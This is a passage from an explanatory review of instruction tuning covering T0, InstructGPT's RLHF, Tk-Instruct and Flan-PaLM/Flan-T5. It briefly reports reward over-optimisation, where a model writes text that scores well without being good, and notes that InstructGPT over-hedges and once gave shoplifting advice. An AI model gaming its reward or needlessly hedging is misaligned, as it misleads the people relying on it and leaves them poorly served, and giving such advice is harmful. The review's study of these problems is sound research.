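The median doesn't show how bad the worst prompts are. On CB, T0's median score across prompts is 78.6 but its mean is 70.1, so some wordings must do much worse than the typical one.

### More prompts per dataset

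To answer the second question, Sanh and colleagues varied the prompts while keeping the training datasets and number of steps fixed. They trained one version on a single randomly chosen prompt per dataset, another on every prompt that expresses the dataset's original task (5.7 per dataset on average), and T0 on all the prompts (8.03 per dataset on average).

Going from 1 prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of 11 datasets and narrowed the interquartile range on seven. Going from 5.7 to 8.03 narrowed the range on eight. In the full results, this second step also raised the median on eight datasets, with small falls on the three completion datasets, although according to the paper's text it raised nine.

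Sanh and colleagues conclude that more prompts lead to better and more robust generalisation. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is modest. If extra prompts had no effect on the spread and each dataset were an independent coin toss, the spread would still narrow on seven or more of 11 datasets about 27% of the time. Most of the accuracy gain also came from the first prompt for each dataset, which raised the average median by 14 points, while all the others added only 5 more.

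About half of the last step's gain comes from CB, where the 14-point rise is eight more correct answers out of 56. When Raffel and colleagues trained a smaller T5 ten times with the same recipe, its scores on CB had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The last step also adds prompts that change the task, so it varies the tasks as well as the wording. Only the step from 1 to 5.7, which added 2.7 points, varies the wording alone.

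Wei and colleagues had found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their prompts helped more because the prompts vary more in length and style, but they didn't test this. The two findings don't differ much, since wording alone produced a gain of under 3 points.

### More datasets

The second robustness experiment kept all available prompts and increased the number of training datasets. It covers only the five inference test sets, which none of the three models had trained on. The table again gives median accuracy.

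| Test dataset | T0 (39 datasets) | T0+ (49) | T0++ (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, part 1 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ANLI, part 2 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, part 3 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| CB | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 81.2 | 65.0 | 84.8 |

Sanh and colleagues write that all five medians rose at both steps, but in their full results three fell from T0 to T0+, with RTE dropping 16 points. T0++ still beat T0 on all five, so adding data helped overall, though not at every step. The added datasets include HellaSwag and COPA, which both test sentence completion. Sanh and colleagues had withheld that task because it might be too close to inference, so some of the gain may come from training on a related task.

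Training on more datasets did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording. The interquartile range narrowed on one of the five test sets after the first addition of datasets and on two after the second. Sanh and colleagues point out that some prompts always perform badly, so the spread grows when the others improve. If a quarter of the prompts stay at 33% while the rest rise from 40% to 50%, the range widens even though no prompt does worse.

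### How sensitive T0 remained

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with GPT-3 on RTE. GPT-3's spread was narrow because it scored close to chance on nine of the ten test prompts. On the tenth, which was the prompt printed in the GPT-3 paper, it scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. The cautious conclusion that T0 "could be more robust" rests on T0's median of 81.2%, which comes from one dataset.

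T0's test prompts came from the same pool as its training prompts, so they were a fairly easy test of robustness, and T0 later did poorly with requests in a different style. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tested the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 with prompts adapted from about 20 tasks to eight datasets, most of which they had not been written for. A dataset's own prompts did best on only one of the eight. On RTE, its own prompts had a median accuracy of 61.4%, while prompts adapted from a set of maths problems reached 73.3%. Listing the answer choices helped, and long prompts did worse. Many of the scores are close to chance, so the exact rankings mean little, but the 12-point gap on RTE suggests that this smaller T0 was quite sensitive to wording.

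Training on varied wordings may be unnecessary when the task itself is in the training data. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) further trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to judge search results, using one fixed instruction per run. He then tested them with ten paraphrases and scored their rankings from 0 to 1. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the scores across paraphrases fell from 0.091 to between 0.027 and 0.030, depending on the training instruction. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 0.013 and showed no statistically reliable change, perhaps because larger models have less sensitivity to remove.

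Choi also found that results can depend on the scoring method. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed to become more sensitive after training when it wrote out its answers, but not when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. All of T0's interquartile ranges come from comparing probabilities, so they may not describe its sensitivity when it writes out its answers.

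### Why prompts help

Sanh and colleagues claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multi-task training and that training in this format improves performance on held-out tasks. The leading explanation at the time for why prompts work was that models learn to understand them as instructions, as a person would. Sanh and colleagues declined to endorse it because other researchers had found that prompts could work without being meaningful. Separate experiments were needed to test whether such models understand their instructions.

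T0's experiments can't show whether its gain came from the tasks, the instructions or both, because its baseline, adapted T5, had no multi-task training. FLAN's comparison with a version trained on bare inputs and outputs is better evidence. The reason for sensitivity to wording is also still unsettled. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks with paraphrased prompts and concluded that the reason is "not entirely clear".

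## InstructGPT and human feedback, compared with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. InstructGPT learned from requests written by or for customers of OpenAI's paid service, and from people's judgements of the answers. OpenAI made it the service's default model in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters). They also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, so academic instruction tuning and RLHF can be compared on the same base model.

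### Where the prompts came from

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI first had to hire about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write some. It found them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The labellers made up their own tasks, wrote instructions with several example questions and answers, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and released it in early 2021. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers' requests to that model. The team removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and never split one customer's prompts between the training and test sets.

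| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to imitate |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT set, about 13,000 prompts, is less varied than its size suggests, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by sampling different sets of worked examples. The answers are also short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers'.

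SFT ran for 16 passes over these data. The loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings of the model's outputs, so the supervised loss was a poor guide to what people liked.

### The reward model

In the second stage, a labeller ranks several answers to the same prompt. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 whose last layer outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, instead of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers, the loss is

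$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

The sum runs over all the pairs, with $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in their scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers $y_w$. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the answer scoring 0.2, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the scores more.

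The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same loss. The team therefore shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the pairs overlap a lot. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step.

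To test how well a reward model generalises to other people, they split the labellers into five groups and trained each model on four of them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Since any two labellers agree on about 73% of pairs, a reward model predicts a labeller's choices roughly as well as another labeller does. A better model could still exceed that rate. If each labeller independently sided with the majority on 84% of pairs, two labellers would agree on 73%, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a labeller's choice 84% of the time.

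### The reinforcement learning objective

In the third stage, the model writes an answer to a customer's prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

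Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's own answers in the first part and over pretraining text in the second.

The term $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for an answer that has become more likely than it was under the supervised model. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the model learns to produce text that scores well without being good. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty is tiny for one token but adds up over a whole answer. If an answer has 100 tokens and each is 1.65 times as likely as before, the logarithm of the ratio is about 50 and the penalty is 1 point, as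 much as the difference between the two answers in the example above. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or at 2, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02.

The term with $\gamma$ is the ordinary pretraining objective, which rewards the model for continuing to predict web text well. The team added it because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on some academic tests. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for each answer the model wrote. "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained with this term. Training covered 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

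### Preferences, and what they cost in compute

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt that put it in an instruction-following mode. Two researchers had competed to write that prompt, with an hour each to experiment, and the team kept the entry that the reward model scored highest. A single good prompt therefore closed a fair part of the gap, much as worked examples had for FLAN's base model.

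The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse there. The results were also similar when new labellers, who had produced none of the training data, judged the outputs. InstructGPT is therefore unlikely to have learned only its own labellers' preferences, but the new labellers came from the same two companies and were probably fairly similar to the original ones.

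In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison measured how well the models answered customers' requests, not their overall ability. On HellaSwag, with no examples in the prompt, the same InstructGPT model scored 55.2% and GPT-3 scored 78.1%.

It does, however, support OpenAI's argument that pleasing customers took less computation by tuning models than by building larger ones. The table's unit, the petaflop/s-day, is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

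| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF with the pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

RLHF took about 12 times as much compute as SFT, partly because the pretraining term doubled the training time. The table leaves out the labellers' work, which is harder to scale up than compute.

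### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some requests, such as summarising an article, call for an answer that uses only the information in the prompt. Labellers found invented facts in 41% of GPT-3's answers to these requests and 21% of InstructGPT's, averaged over the three model sizes.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often prompt answers based on popular misconceptions, is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues first reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the conference version of the paper they wrote only "more often". They acknowledge that automatic scoring, which had put the rise at 25% to 69% for the largest model, overstated the gains. Human raters found improvements that the team calls "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

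To measure toxicity, the team had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings and scored the completions with an automatic classifier. The table gives the average scores of the largest models, where higher means more toxic.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
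| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be polite, much more toxic when told to be offensive, and about the same with no instruction. RLHF seems to have made it better at following both kinds of instruction, rather than less inclined to toxicity. The SFT model did well on toxicity, but labellers liked its completions least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

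InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "he" or "she", and treat a model as unbiased if it finds both equally likely. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT favoured one sentence more strongly than GPT-3 did. The tests measure only how certain a model is, so this stronger preference need not reflect stereotypes.

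### GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues compared their method with academic instruction tuning by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on T0++'s, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Both versions beat plain GPT-3 and did about as well as GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt.

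Too little training is an unlikely explanation. The reward model's scores for the FLAN version stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, and the team tested each version's highest-scoring checkpoint.

However, InstructGPT differs from the FLAN and T0 versions in data as well as method. The SFT model helps to separate the two, because it was trained on OpenAI's demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Against the SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN version 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. Labellers therefore preferred SFT on 13,000 demonstrations to SFT on a million academic examples by nearly as wide a margin as they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model.

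The reward model's formula can be used to convert win rates into score differences, which gives a rough way to divide up InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN version. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model corresponds to 1.01 points, and the SFT model's 70.2% against the FLAN version corresponds to 0.86. By this estimate, a little under half of the lead comes from the demonstrations. The estimate is crude, since the two differences together predict that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, and it did so 78% of the time.

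The other half is not purely an effect of reinforcement learning either. The SFT model was trained on only 1,430 customer prompts, while the later stages used more than 57,000 and much more human judgement. The demonstrations were also short, and many customers wanted longer text. Some of InstructGPT's advantage over SFT may therefore come from training on more of the right kind of request. Ouyang and colleagues do not report two experiments that would have helped: SFT on many more customer prompts, with as much labelling effort as RLHF received, and RLHF starting from the FLAN version.

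The test favoured OpenAI's data. Its prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers, who had submitted them to an earlier InstructGPT model. About 57% of the prompts in the reward model's data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Academic collections have nearly the opposite balance, because classification and question answering are easy to score automatically. A model trained mostly to output labels or short phrases is badly prepared for open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

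The comparison with InstructGPT shows that the FLAN and T0 data did not prepare a model well for customers' requests, which are the right test for a company. It is much weaker evidence about whether human preferences are a better training signal than reference answers.

### Tk-Instruct and a test on academic tasks

A test by Wang and colleagues gave the opposite result. With the help of 88 contributors, they built *Super-NaturalInstructions*, whose instructions are full task definitions averaging 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 of its tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. The English test used 119 tasks from 12 withheld categories, and they excluded from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. Every model received the definition and two worked examples. The table gives Rouge-L scores.

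| Model | Parameters | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted T5 | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by almost 10 points with a sixteenth of the parameters. Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. On 35 non-English tasks, a multilingual version scored 66.1 and InstructGPT scored 52.8. Copying the output of a random worked example already scores 50.3 on those tasks.

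The InstructGPT model in this test probably had no reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence that supervised training beats RLHF. Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-001, a model available through OpenAI's service. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI made that model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI had stated in a footnote to its announcement that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. The test essentially compared two supervised models trained on different data, although human ratings helped select the data for text-davinci-001.

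Tk-Instruct also benefited from a familiar format, having trained on hundreds of tasks with the same layout and mostly short answers. Rouge-L penalises correct but wordy answers. If the reference is "2", "The answer is 2" scores only 0.4. A model trained to satisfy customers is more likely to write the full sentence.

T0's result is more surprising, because T0 had also trained on a wide range of academic tasks and yet gained only 2 points over adapted T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions differed too much in style from T0's prompts. In another experiment that makes this plausible, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on definitions, on worked examples or on both, and tested each model with every format.

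| Trained on | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained only on worked examples scored 22.4 when it was given only a definition, less than half the score of the model trained on definitions. Training on both formats nearly removed the problem. An instruction-tuned model can evidently do well on unseen tasks in a format it was trained on and badly on the same tasks in another format.

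Scores also rose steadily each time Wang and colleagues multiplied the number of training tasks, but using more than about 64 examples per task brought no further improvement. A T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 of a T5 about four times its size trained on 128 tasks. This agrees with FLAN's finding that more datasets help, and extends it to a much larger collection.

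### The alignment tax

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some things it could already do, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worry about it because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones are less capable.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. DROP questions can require counting or arithmetic based on a passage, and SQuAD questions may have no answer in the passage. Scores for both measure word overlap with the reference answer, and translation scores use BLEU.

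| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
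| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

RLHF without the pretraining term lowered every score here, including few-shot SQuAD by 18 points. Adding the term recovered most of the loss and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on zero-shot DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also contributed to the losses. On zero-shot DROP, the SFT model lost almost as much as the RLHF models. With four worked examples, it did as well as GPT-3, so it could probably still answer the questions and had mainly stopped answering in the expected form. Few-shot scores are therefore a better measure of lost ability. By that measure, RLHF alone caused substantial losses, while InstructGPT was about 2 points behind GPT-3 on DROP, 3 behind on translation and level on SQuAD.

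Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler remedy, didn't work. Even when the team raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, DROP and SQuAD scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell a lot. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities those prompts don't require, whereas pretraining text exercises a much wider range. Even with the pretraining term, the small model's DROP and SQuAD scores fell slightly below GPT-3's when the team doubled the length of training.

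*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later reported the same trade-off, with a pronounced tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. Of the wide range of methods tested, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between preference and retained ability.

The alignment tax is still an open problem. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce it by choosing the preference data, and defines it as the fall in a model's average score over a set of general tests. An average can mask a loss on one test with a gain on another, and InstructGPT had such mixed results, improving on HellaSwag but getting worse on zero-shot DROP. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a loss that varies by task in models trained with a form of direct preference optimisation, which needs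 no separate reward model.

### Whose preferences the model learned

The human feedback for InstructGPT came from a small group of paid labellers. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI had chosen labellers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers on which text was sensitive and which answers were better.

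The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model through the labelling instructions. They asked labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. The instructions also changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to test it, and it gave advice when asked how to shoplift without getting caught.

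Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined which tasks it was trained on. They were an unusual group, since OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The labellers could not see how a customer would use an answer.

The method also has no good way to represent disagreement. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit cost, and the reward model gives each answer one score regardless of who is asking. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model's loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 points higher than B. Ignoring the pretraining term, the reinforcement learning objective is then highest when the model's odds of writing A instead of B are $e^{0.85/\beta}$ times their original value. With $\beta$ at 0.02, that is more than a billion billion times. Real training stops far short of this, but it pushes the model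 towards almost always choosing A, even though 30% of labellers prefer B.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that much disagreement between labellers reflects real differences in interpretation and values. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about model answers are subjective and depend on context. One response is to train for several groups at once, but this can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

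Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that people often produce an opinion on the spot when asked for one, so the labels may not record preferences at all. In two RLHF datasets, removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority judgement about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, which were a small part of InstructGPT's data. About 8% of the prompts used to train its reward model asked for opinions, and about 1% asked for moral judgements. Labellers probably have firmer views on whether a summary is accurate or a shopping list is complete.

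## Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5, with more tasks and worked reasoning

While OpenAI was tuning GPT-3 on customers' requests, Google stayed with academic data and used much more of it. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022, with a journal version in 2024) describes models tuned on 1,836 tasks, compared with the first FLAN's 62 datasets. The models include Flan-PaLM, based on Google's GPT-style model PaLM in sizes up to 540 billion parameters, and Flan-T5, based on the same adapted T5 as T0. The smallest T5 has about 80 million parameters.

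### What the mixture contained

The tasks came from four sources: FLAN's own datasets with some dialogue and programming tasks added, the T0 datasets that FLAN lacked, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and nine datasets with written reasoning. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of the data and methods, reports that *Super-NaturalInstructions* supplied about 1,550 of the tasks but only a quarter of the training mixture. The FLAN datasets and their additions made up 46% and the T0 datasets 28%, which left very little for the reasoning datasets. The collections count tasks differently, so going from 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks did not make the training data 30 times as varied.

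Some prompts gave only an instruction, some added worked examples, and some asked for a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before the answer. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that tuning the largest PaLM took 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it. InstructGPT's supervised stage took a similar share of pretraining compute, and its RLHF took a much larger one.

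### Gains by model size

Flan-PaLM 540B scored 9.4 points higher than PaLM 540B on a rescaled average of four test suites:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), 23 tasks on which PaLM had scored below human raters
- TyDiQA, questions about passages in 11 languages
- MGSM, school mathematics in several languages

Some gains were much larger than the average. Prompt Engineering Guide's summary of the paper, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, lists a 14.9% rise on TyDiQA with one worked example.

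Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU with five worked examples, a record in 2022, as The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reported. Frontier models now match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, the top 15 models all scored at least 87% by early 2026, and the best scored 91.2%.

The gains for T5 were even larger. The table shows results from *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which tested many open models before and after tuning. In CRASS, the model must reason about what would have happened if events had gone differently, and in HumanEval it must write short programs.

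| Test | T5, 3 billion | Flan-T5, 3 billion | T5, 11 billion | Flan-T5, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.3 | 49.2 | 25.2 | 54.5 |
| BBH | 24.3 | 40.2 | 30.3 | 43.9 |
| DROP | 12.6 | 56.3 | 17.5 | 67.2 |
| CRASS | 31.0 | 91.2 | 33.6 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so untuned T5 was guessing, and part of its gain from tuning probably comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. DROP was among FLAN's training datasets, so it isn't an unseen task here. Tuning did not improve programming, even though the mixture contained some programming tasks.

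The gains also depend heavily on the base model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned Meta's LLaMA models on a mixture of Flan data and six other datasets. MMLU scores rose by 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.0 at 13 billion, 3.1 at 30 billion and 0.5 at 65 billion. They conclude that tuning adds little to abilities already strong in the base model. Still, the gains for the smaller T5 and LLaMA models are further evidence that instruction tuning does not always harm small models, even though it harmed FLAN's smaller versions.

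### Where more tasks stopped helping

Instruction tuning on 282 tasks improved PaLM a lot, but increasing the number to 1,836 improved it only slightly more, according to The Decoder. This doesn't necessarily mean that a few hundred tasks are enough.

However, Longpre and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set. MMLU accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. Every size except the smallest did best with the full set. Scores on tasks that were always in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though less in the larger models. Wei and colleagues had suggested that FLAN's small versions got worse because of limited capacity. The T5 results indicate that this may be a real constraint,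 but on unseen tasks it showed up only in the smallest model.

Part of the difference in gains arises because going from 8 tasks to 282 is about five doublings, while going from 282 to 1,836 is fewer than three. Even if every doubling gave the same gain, the second increase would add less than the first.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. The last step for PaLM added 1,554 tasks, almost exactly the number that came from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, so it seems to have added that one collection, which has a uniform layout. The random subsets for T5 drew on all the sources. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture. Leaving out *Super-NaturalInstructions* lowered MMLU accuracy only from 47.3 to 46.8, while leaving out the much smaller T0 group lowered it to 44.7. The plateau is therefore better evidence about *Super-NaturalInstructions*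 than about the number of tasks in general.

### What happens without written reasoning

A chain-of-thought example trains the model to produce the reasoning steps as well as the answer. For "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. How many are left?", the target might be "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 20 = 16. The answer is 16." The target in an ordinary example would be just "16".

Chung and colleagues found that tuning PaLM without examples of worked reasoning made it better at answering directly but worse at written reasoning. Adding the nine reasoning datasets made it better at written reasoning than the untuned model. Flan-PaLM also no longer needed a worked example in the prompt, because asking it to reason step by step was enough.

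Longpre and colleagues ran a similar test on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, removing one component of the recipe at a time. The reasoning column is an average over five datasets of mathematics and commonsense questions.

| Training mixture | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Reasoning, zero-shot | BBH answered directly, few-shot | BBH with written reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
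| Full recipe | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| No reasoning data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| No added inverted tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 23.3 |

Without reasoning data, the model scored 30.0 on BBH when it answered directly and 12.0 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Removing the inverted tasks or the balancing instead lowered the score with written reasoning almost as much, so the drop is not specific to reasoning data.

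The experiment that left out one source at a time gives clearer evidence. Removing the reasoning datasets cut the average on the five reasoning tests from 41.4 to 29.1, while removing any other source left it between 38.6 and 43.4. But three of the five tests were related to the training data. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists the nine reasoning datasets used in training. Two of them, GSM8K and StrategyQA, are also among the tests, and a third, ECQA, consists of explanations for questions in CommonsenseQA, another of the tests. Part of the 12-point difference therefore comes from practice on datasets related to the tests.

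The LLaMA results are a useful check because they come from a different base model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter version on one collection at a time and tested it with prompts that included worked solutions (eight for GSM8K and three for BBH).

| Tuning data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 39.3 |
| *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 4.0 | 4.5 |
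| Flan 2022 | 20.0 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning datasets | 40.0 | 41.9 |

Training on *Super-NaturalInstructions* reduced the model's BBH score to nearly zero, even though each prompt demonstrated how to reason through the problem. The same data raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.7. The hundreds of tasks with short, immediate answers had probably trained the model to answer that way. The gain on GSM8K from the reasoning datasets again came partly from practice, but those datasets also raised the BBH score slightly.

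Instruction tuning can therefore teach a model to do tasks on new subjects while the model loses a way of answering that the training data never required. Testing on an "unseen" task category measures only whether the model can handle new subjects. The pattern also appears beyond the 2022 models. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuning smaller models on data without complex reasoning lowered their accuracy on harder tasks, most of all in mathematics.

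Nine datasets of worked reasoning were enough for PaLM, probably because it could already reason in writing before tuning, but not for Flan-T5. Kim and colleagues found that Flan-T5 often wrote no reasoning even when asked to think step by step, so they had to force it to write at least eight tokens. The 11-billion-parameter version then scored 38.6 on BBH, lower than the 41.0 it scored when it answered directly.

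They blame the imbalance between nine reasoning tasks and 1,827 others. To correct it, they had OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 of the Flan tasks, giving it the correct answer each time, and trained Flan-T5 further on the results. When the 3-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning, its score rose from 34.1 to 38.4, above the 36.2 it got by answering directly. The 11-billion-parameter model's score with written reasoning rose to 42.2, still no better than the 42.6 it got by answering directly.

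### Mixed prompts, inverted tasks and balanced sources

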